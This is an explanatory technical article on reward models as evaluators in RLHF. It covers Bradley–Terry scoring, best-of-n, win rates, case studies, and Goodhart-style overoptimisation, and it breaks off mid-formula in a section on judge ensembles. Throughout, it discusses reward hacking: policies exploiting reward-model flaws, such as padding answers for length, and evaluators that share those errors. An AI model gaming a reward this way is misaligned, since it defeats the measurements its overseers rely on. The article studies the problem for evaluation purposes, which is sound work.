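# Held-out reward models as evaluators of aligned language models

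## Reward models and how they turn responses into scores

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, an estimate of how much people would like the response. After a language model has learned to predict text, chatbot developers use reward models to train it to give helpful and harmless answers. The language model being trained (called the "policy" in reinforcement learning) writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an optimisation procedure adjusts the policy towards responses that score well. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

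Reward models can also be used for evaluation. Collecting new human comparisons is slow and expensive, so researchers often use a reward model to check whether a new policy is better than the old one. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, argues that reward models and automatic evaluation metrics do much the same job under different names, since both score the quality of generated text, one to train a system and the other to measure it. Problems arise when one model, or two closely related models, do both jobs for the same policy. The *training reward* is the scoring signal that developers optimised a policy to satisfy, and the *evaluator* is the model whose scores they report afterwards. A *held-out reward model* is an evaluator that was not itself the training reward, though it may have been trained on the same labels or built from the same pretrained network.

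### Fitting a network to comparisons

Reward models are trained on judgements about pairs of responses. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic had crowdworkers hold open-ended conversations with an assistant. At every turn, the worker saw two candidate responses and, in the helpfulness task, picked the better one. OpenAI's InstructGPT project, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), hired about 40 contractors, who ranked between four and nine responses per prompt; a ranking of nine contains 36 pairs. People often disagree about which response is better. InstructGPT's labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowdworkers only about 63% of the time. Because human labels are expensive,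 developers also have a strong language model choose between responses using a written rubric.

The network is usually a converted language model. Lambert's online textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the standard design, in which the network processes the prompt and the response, and a small added layer turns its internal state at the last token (a word or word fragment) into one number.

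What ties that number to human choices is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired contests. Write r(x, y) for the score of response y to prompt x. The probability that a judge prefers y₁ to y₂ is then

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The predicted preference between two responses depends only on the gap between their scores. With a gap of 0, the prediction is an even split. With a gap of 1, 73% of judgements are predicted to favour the higher-scoring response, rising to 88% with a gap of 2 and 95% with a gap of 3. Elo ratings, used in chess, have the same mathematical form, and Bai and colleagues calculate that one point of reward-model score is worth about 174 Elo points.

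Training adjusts the network to make the labellers' actual choices as probable as possible. For each pair the loss is

loss = −log σ( r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected) )

Suppose the network scores the first response one point above the second. If the labeller preferred the first, the loss is 0.31. If the labeller preferred the second, the loss is 1.31, and the resulting correction to the gap is 2.7 times as strong. Because labellers disagree, these opposing corrections balance at a finite gap. If 73% of labellers would choose the first response, the average loss is lowest when the gap is 1, so a one-point gap represents a 73% preference for the higher-scored response.

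Bai and colleagues found that reward models trained only on helpfulness comparisons predicted held-out preferences with very nearly the accuracy their scores implied, while models trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness data were slightly under-confident. They also found that calibration worsened at high scores, which is where optimisation pushes a policy.

### The missing zero

Bradley–Terry training fixes the gaps between responses to one prompt and nothing else. Take any reward model and add an amount c(x) that depends on the prompt but not on the response. For two responses to the same prompt,

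[ r(x, y₁) + c(x) ] − [ r(x, y₂) + c(x) ] = r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)

so every predicted preference stays as it was, and so does the loss. Scores of 2 and 1 carry the same information as scores of 102 and 101, and as far as the loss is concerned a network could use the first pair of numbers for a question about cooking and the second for a question about tax. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, call the model "underdetermined" for this reason. *ResponseRank* (2025) makes the same point about whole domains: if labellers compare poems with poems and code with code, the data give no grounds for comparing a poem's score with a program's. Labellers could in principle compare responses to different prompts, and *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) points out that nothing in the theory forbids it. The usual datasets contain no such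 comparisons.

A mean score of 3.2 over a test set has no meaning by itself, because a different choice of the per-prompt offset c(x) could have made it −40. The difference between two policies' means is meaningful provided that the same reward model graded both on the same prompts, because each prompt's offset then cancels. If the policies answered different prompts, the offsets remain in the difference. They also remain in a comparison of one policy's scores on different kinds of prompts, so higher scores on coding than on poetry don't show that the policy is better at coding.

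Raw scores from two different reward models are not comparable, so researchers usually shift them. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, shifted every reward model's scores so that the starting policy averaged zero. The InstructGPT team instead set the mean score of answers written by their labellers to zero. One such shift is enough for a mean over a fixed set of prompts, because the average of c(x) over those prompts is a constant. The scale must be adjusted separately, because two models may give the same difference in quality score gaps of different sizes. Gao and colleagues rescaled their trained reward models against a validation set, while *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions* (2026) maps each model's lowest score to 0 and its highest to 1.

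None of these operations removes offsets that vary from prompt to prompt. If several reward models are combined and each has its own offset c(x), the minimum or median of their scores is meaningless. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore add a small penalty to the training loss that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero.

In practice, the offsets are less arbitrary than the algebra allows. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, took 1,512 responses to 378 prompts, each with a human helpfulness rating from 0 to 4, and kept the 30% that a reward model scored highest. Across six open reward models, the kept responses had average ratings between 3.20 and 3.33, compared with 2.83 for a random selection. The researchers then subtracted from each score the average score of the other responses to the same prompt, which doesn't change the ranking within a prompt. With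 these adjusted scores, the average rating of the kept responses fell for all six models, by between 0.07 and 0.33 points. The two largest drops were among the three models trained on pairwise preferences, so models trained this way learn something about which prompts attract good answers. The pairwise loss doesn't require this, so it would be unwise to rely on it in a reward model that nobody has checked.

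### How a policy climbs a reward

In reinforcement learning the policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm changes the policy's weights so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Left alone, this process can carry the policy far from the kind of text on which the reward model learned its trade. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for distance and maximise

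average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where π is the trained policy, π₀ the model it started from, and β the strength of the penalty. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of log[ π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ] over the responses that the trained policy writes. It is zero when the two models behave identically and grows as the policy comes to favour responses that its starting model would seldom have produced. Prompt offsets do no harm here: Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, show that two rewards differing only by a function of the prompt have the same optimal policy.

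Best-of-n sampling leaves the weights alone. The model draws n responses to a prompt and the system returns the one that the reward model scores highest. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) calls the result a "mildly optimized policy requiring no training", and gives a formula for its distance from the starting model:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

With natural logarithms, the formula gives a KL divergence of 1.8 for 16 draws and 5.9 for 1,000. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this value, which papers had quoted as exact for some years, is an upper bound. The bound is close only if the model rarely produces the same response twice among its n draws. For a model with just two equally likely answers, the true divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69, while the formula's value grows without limit as n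 increases. Long chatbot answers seldom repeat word for word, so the formula should be accurate enough for them. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n for a comparable change in reward, so equal divergences do not mean equal amounts of optimisation.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, does without a separate reward model. It trains the policy on the preference pairs themselves, with the loss

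loss = −log σ( β log[ π(chosen | x) / π₀(chosen | x) ] − β log[ π(rejected | x) / π₀(rejected | x) ] )

This is the Bradley–Terry loss with β log(π/π₀) in place of the score. Over-optimisation can still occur without an explicit reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports it in DPO and related methods, using GPT-4's verdicts to measure quality. If the labels for the better response in each pair came from a reward model, that model is still indirectly the training reward.

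### Grading the finished policy

To evaluate a trained policy with a reward model, researchers fix a list of test prompts and generate a response to each from both the policy and a baseline, often the model before this training. The reward model scores each response given its prompt. The researchers then report either the mean score of each policy or a win rate, the share of prompts on which the trained policy's response outscores the baseline's. Eisenstein and colleagues report both, using a large reward model to grade policies that they had optimised against smaller ones.

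The two summaries can point in opposite directions, as these invented scores show.

| Test prompt | Starting model | Trained policy | Gap | Predicted preference for trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 3.0 | +1.0 | 73% |
| 2 | −1.5 | −1.0 | +0.5 | 62% |
| 3 | 0.5 | 1.0 | +0.5 | 62% |
| 4 | 4.0 | 1.0 | −3.0 | 5% |
| Mean | 1.25 | 1.00 | −0.25 | 51% |

The trained policy has a win rate of 75% but a lower mean score, because its loss on one prompt is larger than its combined gains on the other three. Adding 10 to both scores for the second prompt would raise the means to 3.75 and 3.50 without changing the gap between them or the win rate.

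A reward-model win rate counts any lead, however slight, as a full win. If a policy's responses score 0.1 higher on every prompt, its win rate is 100%, yet the Bradley–Terry formula predicts that people would choose those responses only about 52% of the time. Even with a perfectly calibrated reward model, the win rate can therefore be far from the one that human judges would produce.

### New prompts and new evaluators

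"Held-out" can refer to the prompts or to the evaluator. Bai and colleagues tracked a policy's score on held-out prompts using the same reward model used to train it. In separate experiments, they held out the evaluator, training a policy against one reward model and scoring it with another.

The choice matters because a training score can mislead in two ways. In overfitting, as Lambert explains, a model memorises its training examples and does worse on new ones, while the measure of performance stays the same. In overoptimisation, the policy gets better at earning high scores from the reward model on both old and new prompts, but the scores no longer match what people want. Quality typically rises at first and then falls, a pattern that simulations have since measured in detail.

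Testing on new prompts reveals whether a policy has overfit its training prompts, but not whether it exploits a flaw in the reward model. For example, if a reward model gives an extra point to long, confident answers whether or not they are correct, the policy learns to write such answers. It keeps writing them on new prompts and still gets the extra point, so its scores on those prompts match its training scores.

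A best-of-n policy can score well on the reward model that selects its responses even if that model doesn't measure quality. Beirami and colleagues prove that, by that model's scores, the policy beats its starting model at most n/(n + 1) of the time, or 94% for n = 16. The win rate is close to this limit when ties are rare, because the top scorer among 17 independent draws is equally likely to be any of them, and 16 of the 17 belong to the best-of-n policy. This argument doesn't depend on quality, so a reward model that assigned random scores would give its own selections the same 94% win rate on any prompts.

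A different evaluator avoids this circularity to the extent that it makes different mistakes. Bai and colleagues trained their two reward models on separate halves of the preference data but still did not call the test conclusive, because both models might fail on the same responses. Eisenstein and colleagues had the same worry about their large evaluator, which was trained on the same labels as the smaller reward models. They therefore also used PaLM 2, a general language model that had not been trained on those labels, to judge which response was better.

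## How studies have used reward models as evaluators

Researchers often need more judgements than people could supply. To tune two training settings, *RLCD* (Yang, Klein and colleagues, 2023) tried 24 combinations and used a reward model to score 1,000 responses from each, a total of 24,000 responses for one method on one task. Human annotators in the same study compared 200 pairs of responses for each pair of methods. A reward model with fixed weights also gives the same response the same score every time, so a later paper can add a method to an old comparison without finding the original annotators, although the model will repeat its errors too.

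The usefulness of such a score depends on what the evaluator shares with the reward model used in training. At one extreme, the two are the same network. They may also be different networks trained on the same comparisons, or they may have learned from different comparisons but share a base model (the pretrained network each started from) or a labeller (whoever chose the better response in each pair). At the other extreme, they share none of these.

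### The training reward as its own judge

In *Reward-aware Preference Optimization*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues at NVIDIA (2025) deliberately used the same reward model for training and evaluation so that they could compare training algorithms. They treated this large model, Nemotron-4-340B-RM, as the "Ground-Truth" judge. A starting model wrote several responses to each of 120,000 prompts. The judge scored them, and the researchers paired the highest-scoring response to each prompt with a random other one. Offline algorithms such as DPO learned from these fixed pairs, while the judge scored fresh responses throughout training for online algorithms. The judge then graded every policy on new prompts.

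Among policies with 8 billion parameters, DPO beat the starting model on 70.5% of test prompts and the best online algorithm beat it on 78.6%. These figures measure how well each algorithm maximises a given reward, so the training reward is the right evaluator. With any other evaluator, a poor result could reflect a flaw in the reward model rather than in the algorithm. Sun and colleagues point out that any reasonable reward model could serve this purpose, because the test assumes its scores are correct. To compare the algorithms fairly, they chose settings on a separate set of prompts. They also compared the KL divergence of the two online algorithms as well as their rewards, since a policy can gain reward simply by moving further from its starting model.

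None of these results measures human preference, and another of the team's experiments shows why that matters. To imitate ordinary RLHF, where developers have only a limited set of human choices, Sun and colleagues trained a new reward model on the judge's comparisons and had the online algorithms optimise that model instead of the judge. The best online algorithm's win rate fell from 78.6% to 57.3%, well below what DPO had achieved. With 70 billion parameters it fell from 85.7% to 52.9%, against 81.7% for DPO. Online training therefore looked best when the policy could optimise the judge directly, and did much worse than DPO when it had only an estimate. During training the learned model's scores kept rising while the judge's scores fell, so the learned model's scores alone would have hidden the failure.

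The same distinction applies to methods that steer a model during generation and to methods that balance several objectives. When a reward model guides generation, its own score shows whether the search is working. When a policy has to trade helpfulness against harmlessness, a plot of one training reward against the other shows how efficiently the method makes the trade. Testing whether people would find the resulting answers more helpful or less harmful requires a separate evaluator.

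### A second reward model

A second network trained on the same labels, like Eisenstein and colleagues' large evaluator, can correct mistakes caused by the first model's small size or by randomness in its training, but it can't be expected to correct mistakes in the labels, because both networks were trained to reproduce them.

Song, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Ranking Optimization for Human Alignment*, also used separate reward models for training and evaluation, "to avoid unfairness". Their method, PRO, trains a policy on ranked lists of responses. It makes the best response more likely relative to all the others, then does the same for the second-best relative to those below it, and so on down the list. Human labels determined the order in lists of two. When the researchers added answers from other chatbots, a reward model ranked the longer lists. The researchers name neither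 the training model nor the evaluator in the main text and refer readers to the code, so the text alone doesn't show whether the two were trained on the same comparisons.

PRO scored 6.52 points higher than ordinary fine-tuning on the evaluator, and 3.1 points higher than RRHF, a rival ranking method. Song and colleagues checked the evaluator by having GPT-4 and three annotators compare PRO's responses with the preferred responses in the dataset. GPT-4 chose PRO's response in 55% of cases and the dataset's in 41%. The annotators chose PRO's in 22.5% and the dataset's in 21.25%, and rated the rest as ties. Song and colleagues took both results as support for their reward model, though the human result supports it only weakly. Neither test compared PRO with the rival algorithms, although the paper used the reward model mainly to rank them.

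An ablation (a test that removes part of a method) in Song and colleagues' study of PRO also gives reason for caution. PRO's training loss includes an ordinary fine-tuning term, which they added to stop the policy from gaining reward at the expense of text quality. On one set of harmlessness prompts, removing the term raised the evaluator's score from 63.0 to 67.2, while BLEU, a measure of word overlap with a reference answer, fell from 12.1 to 6.9. This doesn't prove that quality fell, because a good answer can differ from the reference, but it does suggest that using a second reward model as the evaluator had not removed the problem the term was meant to solve.

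### RLCD's evaluator trained on human preferences

Yang and colleagues evaluated their policy with a reward model trained on labels they had not used to train the policy. Their training method, RLCD, needs no human preferences. A language model answers each prompt twice, once with a note such as "(harmless response)" added to the prompt and once with "(harmful response)". The researchers label the first answer as better without checking it, train a separate reward model on these pairs and optimise a LLaMA-7B policy against that model.

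Yang and colleagues compared RLCD with LLaMA-7B without further training and with two other methods, RLAIF and context distillation. In RLAIF, a language model chooses the better of two ordinary responses, and these choices are used to train the reward model. Context distillation fine-tunes the policy on the answers written with the favourable note. The prompts came from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness datasets, which also contain human preferences that none of the main experiments had used. Yang and colleagues trained a held-out reward model on those preferences, again starting from LLaMA-7B, and used it to score the finished policies. Its mean scores appear below, with separate columns for training data produced by the 7-billion and 30-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA.

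| Method | Harmlessness, 7B data | Helpfulness, 7B data | Harmlessness, 30B data | Helpfulness, 30B data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained LLaMA-7B | 0.26 | −1.01 | 0.26 | −1.01 |
| Context distillation | 0.80 | −0.19 | 1.07 | −0.28 |
| RLAIF | 1.11 | 0.06 | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| RLCD | 1.43 | 0.98 | 1.28 | 0.80 |

RLCD came first in every column except helpfulness with 30B data, where RLAIF was slightly ahead. Yang and colleagues say the evaluator "isn't perfect for our purposes", because Anthropic's instructions to its human labellers may not match the prompts that defined helpfulness and harmlessness in the study's own training.

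The two kinds of reward model were trained on different labels. On harmlessness prompts, the held-out model agreed with RLCD's automatic labels for only 54% of pairs with 7B data and 60% with 30B data. The team also chose each method's training settings using that method's own reward model, so the held-out model had no influence on which policies it would later score. But the two kinds of reward model shared a base model, a training procedure and a source of prompts. If reward models built from LLaMA-7B tend to overrate long answers, for example, both the training reward and the evaluator could do so. With 7B data, RLCD's answers to the helpfulness prompts averaged 118 tokens, while those of RLAIF and context distillation averaged about 35. Yang and colleagues suggest that longer answers may simply be more helpful, but the held-out score can't distinguish that from a shared bias toward length.

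Human annotators broadly confirmed RLCD's first place. In the exceptional case, they rated RLCD and RLAIF almost equally, at 4.51 and 4.49 on a scale where the two ratings add up to nine. The order of the other methods is less certain. For harmlessness with 7B data, the held-out model scored RLAIF far above the untrained model. But annotators gave RLCD a slightly larger lead over RLAIF (5.62 to 3.38) than over the untrained model (5.44 to 3.56), and GPT-4's choices showed the same pattern. Nobody compared RLAIF with the untrained model directly, but these results give no sign that RLAIF was less harmful, so the held-out model may well have been wrong about second place.

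### "Golden" reward models

Studies can also use evaluators built by other developers. In *InverseRLignment*, Sun and van der Schaar (2024) used two public reward models, which they called "golden", to test a method that learns from example answers written by GPT-4. They fine-tuned a policy on these answers, then trained a reward model to tell the fine-tuned policy's responses from those of the original model, and used it for best-of-n sampling. The public reward models were not used in this training, but they belonged to the same model families as the policies. A reward model based on GPT-2-large graded a GPT-2 policy for harmlessness, and one based on Gemma-2B graded a Gemma policy of the same size for helpfulness.

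The golden reward model was independent enough to expose a bad training reward. For comparison, Sun and van der Schaar also trained a reward model to distinguish GPT-4's answers from the original model's. When this model was used for best-of-n sampling, its own scores could only improve as n grew. On the harmlessness task, however, the golden score fell from 1.69 with two draws to 1.33 with fifty, whereas it rose from 1.90 to 2.33 with the reward model they recommend. They argue that a model trained to recognize GPT-4's answers learns incidental features of GPT-4's writing, such as its choice of verbs, instead of what makes an answer good.

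The comparison with a reward model trained on human preferences is harder to interpret. With fifty draws, that model reached a golden score of only 2.06 on harmlessness. The paper identifies the golden models but doesn't describe their training data, so readers can't tell whether they were trained on the same human comparisons as the human-preference model, which might have raised its scores. GPT-4, the second judge, also favoured the recommended method on harmlessness, by 42% to 23% with the rest ties, but favoured the human-preference model on helpfulness, by 38% to 32%. However, GPT-4 had written the example answers, so it too was connected to the training signal.

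### Separate data, labellers and base models

None of the reward models described so far was independent of the training reward in all these respects, but some LLM judges come closer. In the RLCD experiments, LLaMA models generated and labelled the training data, and GPT-4, which had no part in either, compared 1,000 pairs of responses for each pair of methods. Using a separate judge in this way guards against shared errors, but the judge can still make its own. For story outlines with training data from the 30B model, GPT-4 preferred RLAIF's outline to RLCD's 64% of the time, while human annotators gave RLCD the higher average rating, 4.76 to 4.24.

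An outside judge can also be less independent than it seems. *Elephant in the Room* (2024) uses GPT-4 to compare PRO policies trained with two reward models, Pythia-1.4B and Starling-34B. On every test set, GPT-4 favoured the policy trained with Starling, and the paper concludes that a better reward model leads to better alignment. But Starling's developers had trained it on rankings made by GPT-4, so some of that policy's advantage may come from agreeing with the judge.

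### Reward models in place of votes

Some benchmarks depend on human votes. On Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, people compare responses from two anonymous chatbots and vote for one, and the site turns the votes into ratings. A benchmark's builders can replace the voters with a reward model, counting the response with the higher score as the winner. This takes little compute because the model scores each response only once. With 20 chatbots, 20 scores per prompt are enough to decide all 190 pairings. Sun and colleagues similarly replaced the LLM judge normally used in AlpacaEval, an existing benchmark, with the reward model Nemotron. They kept the benchmark's 805 prompts and reported Nemotron's scores and win rates.

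Counting even a slight lead as a full win distorts the ratings. If one chatbot scores 0.1 points higher than another on every prompt, it wins every contest, and no finite Elo gap is large enough to fit the results. Using the Bradley–Terry probability instead gives a barely noticeable gap of about 17 Elo points. Human votes don't usually cause this problem, because people disagree about close calls.

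Keeping the evaluator independent of the training reward is also harder on a leaderboard than within one experiment. Each chatbot has its own training reward, and the evaluator may be closely related to some of these rewards and not to others. A developer who trained against a public reward model would have an advantage over the other entrants on any leaderboard that used that model, or a closely related one, to compare chatbots.

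### What a paper needs to disclose

To judge whether an evaluator is independent of the training reward, readers need the exact name and version of both, and the preference comparisons, labellers and base model used to build each. If the policy was trained without an explicit reward model, the paper should identify the people or models that chose the preferred responses or wrote the example answers. Readers need the same information for every method compared, because an evaluator may be unrelated to the new method but closely related to a baseline.

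Researchers should also report which score they used to choose training settings and decide when to stop training. If they train 24 versions of a policy and keep the one that the evaluator scores highest, they have done best-of-24 selection against the evaluator, even if they never trained on its scores. The evaluator's scores for the chosen version will tend to be too high, even on new prompts.

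## The statistics of an evaluator that shares errors with the training reward

A small statistical model gives the size of the bias that shared errors cause. Take one prompt and all the responses that the starting model might write to it. Let Q be the true quality of a response, and write its two scores as

P = Q + C + U (training reward)

E = Q + C + V (evaluator)

C is the error that the two models share. If both give long answers an undeserved bonus, that bonus is part of C. U is the training reward's private error, and V is the evaluator's. We measure each term relative to its average for the prompt, which removes prompt offsets. We assume that both models score on the same scale as Q, and that Q, C, U and V are independent and normally distributed.

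### How much of a gain carries over

When E and P are jointly normal, the average value of E among responses with a given P lies on a straight line:

average of E given P = P × Cov(E, P) / Var(P)

Best-of-n sampling looks only at P. The winning response therefore has, on average, the same E as any other response with that P, and the gain in one score follows from the gain in the other:

gain in E = gain in P × [Var(Q) + Var(C)] / [Var(Q) + Var(C) + Var(U)]

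For true quality, the numerator is Var(Q) alone. V appears in neither formula because choosing responses by P does not affect it. The same slopes hold for reinforcement learning that reaches the optimum of the KL-penalised objective, since that optimum multiplies each response's probability by a factor that depends only on P.

Let Q have a variance of 1, and C, U and V a variance of 0.5 each. P then has a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.41. The best of 16 draws from a normal distribution lies on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so best-of-16 sampling raises P by 2.50.

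| | Variance | Average rise under best-of-16 |
|---|---|---|
| True quality Q | 1.0 | 1.25 |
| Shared error C | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| Private error U | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| Private error V | 0.5 | 0 |
| Training reward P | 2.0 | 2.50 |
| Evaluator E | 2.0 | 1.87 |

The evaluator does not share the training reward's private error, but the gain it measures is still 50% larger than the real gain. The percentage would be the same for best-of-4 or best-of-1,000, because the ratio of the measured gain to the real gain is [Var(Q) + Var(C)] / Var(Q), which does not depend on n.

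A less accurate evaluator can be better at measuring the gain from optimisation. E has a correlation of 0.71 with true quality. An evaluator that shares no errors with the training reward but has an error variance of 3 would have a correlation of only 0.5, and would pick the better of two ordinary responses less often. Yet the gain it measured would average 1.25, which is the true gain, because none of its errors influenced the selection. Accuracy on a test set of human preferences is therefore a poor guide to how well an evaluator will measure the gain.

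### A better method that loses

Suppose a rival team trains a reward model that shares no errors with E and whose private error has a variance of 0.39. Best-of-16 sampling with this model raises true quality by 1.5. The evaluator's score for the rival also rises by 1.5, while its score for the first method rises by 1.87. The evaluator therefore scores the rival's responses 0.37 points lower than the first method's, even though their true quality is 0.25 points higher.

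Testing on more prompts makes the evaluator more likely to favour the worse method. If each team draws its own responses, the difference between their evaluator scores on a single prompt has a standard deviation of about 1.6. Because of this noise, the better method comes out ahead about a quarter of the time with 10 prompts, but only about 1% of the time with 100. With 10,000, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.34 to 0.41 in favour of the worse method. More prompts average out the private errors and the randomness in drawing responses, but the worse method chose its responses partly for C, which raises its expected score on every prompt.

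A small amount of shared error is enough to reverse the ranking. If the variance of each model's total error stays at 1 and only the shared part changes, the first method overtakes the rival once the correlation between the two models' errors passes about 0.2.

The bias matters less when every method optimises the same training reward. Each method then accumulates shared error in proportion to its real gain, so in the normal model the evaluator overstates all the gains but ranks them correctly. A related evaluator is therefore safer for comparing two training algorithms than for comparing two reward models.

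### Regressional Goodhart and three other failures

The gap between the training reward's gain of 2.50 and the true gain of 1.25 is an example of Goodhart's law, usually quoted as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this happens.

Manheim and Garrabrant call the simplest form of Goodhart's law regressional Goodhart. Anyone who selects on an imperfect measure also selects for its errors, so the winner's quality is lower than its score. They write that this "cannot be avoided", whereas *Embedded Agency* (2019) says it is apparently the easiest form to beat, using Bayes' rule. Both are right, because someone who knows the variances can halve the gain of 2.50 to get an unbiased estimate of quality, but this doesn't improve the chosen response. Correcting the related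 evaluator would require knowing the variance of C, which is much harder to find out.

In extremal Goodhart, selection pushes responses into a region where the relationship between score and quality no longer holds. The learned relationship may have been too simple, or the true one may change, as when a wind gauge reads too low in winds above its design limit. Gao and colleagues give the example of a reward model trained on data in which longer answers were always better. The model may learn that longer is always better, even though this stops being true beyond some length.

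Causal Goodhart occurs when a policy optimizes something that correlates with quality but doesn't cause it. Informative answers tend to be both long and good, so a reward model may learn to treat length as a sign of quality. A policy can then gain reward by padding its answers without making them more informative. Adversarial Goodhart occurs when another agent exploits the measure for its own purposes. Gao and colleagues thought their 2022 models were too weak to do this, and warned that their results might not extend to models that could.

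Extremal and causal failures can both start in the preference data, so they tend to belong to C when the evaluator and the training reward are trained on the same comparisons.

### Why quality can fall

In the normal model, quality is a linear function of P, so it can't rise and then fall. Gao and colleagues derive the same formula for a reward made of true quality plus independent normal noise. They conclude that if regressional Goodhart were the only problem, quality would rise with every increase in the training reward. The curves they measured rise and then fall, and they attribute this mainly to extremal Goodhart.

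Letting quality and error be correlated doesn't change this, as long as they stay jointly normal. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, work out the slope for that case:

gain in Q / gain in P = [Var(Q) + Cov(Q, error)] / [Var(Q) + Var(error) + 2 Cov(Q, error)]

The slope is positive whenever quality varies more than the error does. It can be negative if the error varies more and tends to be high where quality is low. When the slope is negative, quality falls from the first step of optimisation.

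In the normal model, the score does become less useful for telling good responses apart at the top of the range. In the worked example, P's correlation with quality is 0.71 over all responses, but only 0.36 among the top sixteenth by score. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that with normal errors this correlation shrinks towards zero as selection gets stricter, though extremely slowly. Majka and El-Mhamdi call the effect "benign" because average quality keeps rising.

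Quality can fall if the size of the error depends on quality. An example comes from Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. Let quality be normal with a standard deviation of 1. Responses within one standard deviation of average quality get a normal error with a standard deviation of 2, and all other responses get no error. The reward is then unbiased at every level of quality. Keeping the 37% of responses with the highest scores gives an average quality of 0.74, but keeping only the top 5% gives 0.34. Excellent responses score exactly what they deserve, and mediocre ones with lucky errors overtake them. (Kwa and colleagues say that average quality tends to 0 as selection becomes ever stricter. The limit is in fact 1, because the most extreme scores come from the upper edge of the error-prone band, but quality does fall a long way first.)

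*Chasing the Tail* (2025) studies a reward model that ranks responses correctly up to a certain quality and in reverse order above it. If the order is reversed for the better half of responses, best-of-4 sampling beats a random response from the starting model 66% of the time. Best-of-16 wins only 56% of the time, and the win rate falls towards 50% with more draws. A test after light optimisation would not have revealed the problem. Scores from an evaluator with the same reversal would rise steadily as the number of draws grows.

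*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) proves that certain mistakes in a training reward make true reward rise faster than training on the true reward would. Whether a mistake helps depends on the starting policy and on how the algorithm updates it, not just on the size of the error. This result concerns training, and an evaluator that shares a helpful mistake can still misjudge the policy that the mistake helped produce.

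### Heavy-tailed errors

Quality can also stop improving because extreme errors are too common. A heavy-tailed distribution, such as that of incomes or financial returns, has a tail that shrinks more slowly than any exponential function. When an independent heavy-tailed error is added to quality, the highest totals nearly always come from responses of ordinary quality with huge errors. Kwa and colleagues prove that if quality has a sufficiently lighter tail than the error, the average quality of the selected responses returns to that of the starting model as selection becomes stricter. They call this "catastrophic Goodhart". If the error is instead light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, average quality grows without limit.

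A KL penalty doesn't rule out the bad case. Suppose that one in a million of the starting model's responses scores above 100, and one in a billion scores above 1,000. A policy that 1% of the time writes a response scoring above 100, and otherwise behaves like the starting model, gains at least a point of average reward with a KL divergence of about 0.08. A policy that 0.1% of the time writes one scoring above 1,000 gains as much with a divergence of about 0.013. The same gain takes less divergence when it comes from rarer, more extreme responses. If the reward were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, a one-point gain would require a divergence of at least 0.5. Policies like the first two exist whenever the reward is heavy-tailed, but Kwa and colleagues point out that training won't necessarily find them.

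In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) measure the weight of the tail with θ, which is 2 for tails like the normal distribution's and below 1 for heavy ones. The largest of n errors can grow as (log n)^(1/θ). Going from 16 draws to 256 doubles log n, which multiplies (log n)^(1/θ) by 1.4 when θ is 2 and by 4 when θ is 0.5. They also show that limiting the Rényi divergence, which gives more weight to large changes in probability than KL does, keeps the reward finite. For the two policies just described, the Rényi divergence of order 2 rises from 4.6 to 6.9 while the KL divergence falls.

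Kwa and colleagues tested whether real reward models are heavy-tailed. Scores from the open reward model Starling 7B-alpha looked roughly normal on 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model. On 30,000 strings of random tokens, a smaller reward model's scores also looked normal, but Starling's were ambiguous. The researchers then searched for token sequences with extreme scores. A policy that used the best one they found 1% of the time would gain only about 0.026 points of reward, for a KL divergence of more than 13. These results suggest light-tailed errors, at least for these two models, though a stronger search might have found more extreme scores. Kwa and colleagues therefore think that the declines in Gao and colleagues' experiments came from a link between error and quality, but they allow that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails than the open ones.

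Majka and El-Mhamdi show that the relationship between error and response quality can matter more than how heavy the error's tail is. In their example, the error follows a power law and large errors occur mostly on poor responses. The average quality of the top-scoring responses falls towards its minimum, and it falls faster when the error's tail is lighter.

If the extreme errors are in U, the error private to the training reward, the training reward rises sharply while E, which doesn't contain U, levels off as quality stops improving. If they are in C, the shared error, E rises sharply along with the training reward.

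### Averaging a panel of judges

One obvious response is to average several reward models. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, analyse how much this helps. Suppose that each of J judges has an error with variance σ², and that the average correlation between two judges' errors is ρ. The error of their average score then has variance

σ² × [ 1/J + ρ (J − 1)/J ]

Four judges with σ² = 1 and ρ = 0.5 have an averaged error with a variance of 0.625. Independent judges would bring it down to 0.25. The effective number of judges, meaning the number of independent judges that would do equally well, is

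J / [1 + (J − 1)ρ]

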